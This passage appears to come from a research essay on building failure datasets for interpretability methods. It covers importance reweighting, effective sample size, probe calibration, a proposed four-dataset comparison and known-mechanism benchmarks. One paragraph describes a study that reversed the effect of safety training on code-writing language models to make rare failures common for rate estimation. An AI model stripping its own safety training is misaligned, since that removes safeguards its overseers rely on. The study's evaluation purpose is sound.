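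The formula is no use if the search frequency is unknown. Nobody can say how likely a verifier was to return one violation rather than another, and a trained adversary favours whatever it learned to exploit. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) avoids this problem with a search that changes the natural frequencies by a known formula. Model checking offers another way out, because the transition probabilities determine how often the policy visits each state on the model checker's list. If $\mu_s$ is the probability of starting in state $s$, the expected number of visits per episode is

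$$v_s = \mu_s + \sum_{s'} v_{s'}\,P(s',s),$$

and weighting each state by $v_s$ turns the list into a description of ordinary use. For any method, deleting duplicates changes the search frequency, so each state that remains should take on the weight of the states it replaces.

Reweighting cannot correct for a type of failure that the search never finds. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found this problem in language models that write code. They made rare failures common by reversing the effect of safety training, then used reweighting to estimate the original failure rate. This worked well on short expressions, which could fail in only one way. Longer functions could fail in several ways, and the altered model did not always produce every type. Some estimates for these functions were far off.

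A state that never occurs in natural data has zero weight in an average over that data. The invented taxi's counterexample therefore contributes nothing to an average over ordinary driving with a ten-unit tank. It still describes taxis with six-unit tanks, and a researcher who uses it should say that it applies to those taxis.

Very unequal weights cause a less obvious problem. The effective number of states is roughly

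$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If one of 200 failures has a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1, the dataset is only about as informative as nine equally weighted failures. Mixing in natural samples limits this loss of information, as *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) explains. If natural samples make up 10% of the data, no weight can exceed 10.

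Probes need a similar correction. If a probe trained on equal numbers of failures and successes gives a state a 99% chance of failure (odds of 99 to 1), the same evidence implies a chance of only about 9% in natural data where successes outnumber failures by 999 to 1. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, studied data with this kind of imbalance, such as records of wars, where events are dozens to thousands of times rarer than non-events.

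### A comparison with four datasets

The missing experiment would run one method on one network with four datasets of, say, 200 states each. The first contains random natural states, the second failures that occurred in ordinary use, and the third failures found by a search. The fourth contains natural successes that resemble the failures in every respect except the outcome. This design is a proposal, though each comparison has precedents.

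| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| Random natural states and matched natural states | The kind of situation, with no failures in either set |
| Matched natural states and natural failures | Whether the policy fails |
| Natural failures and searched failures | How the researcher found the failure |
| Random natural states and searched failures | All of the above |

The last comparison shows which data to use, but only the others can explain why. Suppose a probe trained with searched failures scores 10 points higher on new failures than one trained with random natural states. If a probe trained with matched natural states gains 9 of those 10 points, nearly all the benefit comes from choosing the right situations, and researchers could get that much without finding any failures. *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (2023) applies this reasoning to groups of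 images. If a network's performance gap between two groups mostly disappears after matching, some other difference between the groups probably caused the gap.

Natural failures and failures found by search may occur in different situations, so half the matched states should match the natural failures and half should match the searched ones. Some searched failures will have no natural counterpart. These should be analyzed separately rather than dropped, because only a search can supply them.

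The network should fail in about one of every 1,000 states, so that all four datasets are practical to build. Probes and autoencoders also need ordinary data, and a probe cannot learn to detect failure from failures alone. Each dataset should therefore be combined with the same large natural sample, and the property a probe learns to detect should be equally common in all four. A difference in how common the property is could change the probe by itself, as the shortcut calculation for low fuel showed. For patching, every state needs to be paired with another state chosen by the same rule.

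Two hundred failures from five flaws are closer to five independent observations than to two hundred. It is worth checking in advance whether the planned dataset could detect a difference of the expected size. Reblitz-Richardson used saved results to show that more data would not have helped the patching experiments whose outcome was at its ceiling. Reblitz-Richardson also warns against comparing two effects by whether each passes a significance threshold. An effect can pass in one dataset and miss in another even if its size barely differs between them, so the analysis should estimate the difference directly.

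### What to measure

A probe should be judged mainly on how accurately it classifies failures from flaws and search runs left out of its training data, along with natural states. Some of the test failures should come from a different search tool. Otherwise, they will share the quirks of the training failures, which gives the searched dataset an unfair advantage.

For patching and features, researchers can intervene on what the method identified and check whether this corrects new failures without breaking correct outputs. They should also run each method on untrained copies of the network. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, 20 copies are enough for a test at the usual 5% significance level.

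Neither outcome shows whether an explanation is right about the mechanism. To test that, researchers need a network whose mechanism they already know. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers with known circuits. Its creators used a compiler called Tracr to translate short programs into network weights, then trained networks that keep the same circuits but have more natural weights and activations. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds descriptions of what 163 components do in 84 such circuits, so researchers can check both the components a method finds and its descriptions of them.

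A known mechanism can also be used to test the usual scores. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size and checked whether the more faithful circuit also agreed more often with the model's answers on new prompts. On four tasks in ordinary language models, the more faithful circuit agreed less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs from automated methods. In one InterpBench network, when the excluded components output zero, the more faithful circuit agreed less often in 71.7% of comparisons with the known mechanism, and in those cases its agreement was 61 percentage points lower on average. A comparison of datasets that relied on faithfulness alone could therefore rank the worse dataset higher.

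These networks have known mechanisms but no planted flaws. *SoundnessBench* (2024) contains 206 counterexamples deliberately trained into networks to test verifiers, but it doesn't record how the networks produce the errors. The four-dataset comparison needs both planted flaws and known mechanisms, and a researcher could get both by writing the flaw into the program before compiling it. A program for the taxi could include the rule "drive towards the destination, but below five units of fuel drive north". The researcher would then know which components carry out the exception, and could count how many of them each dataset helps a method to find.
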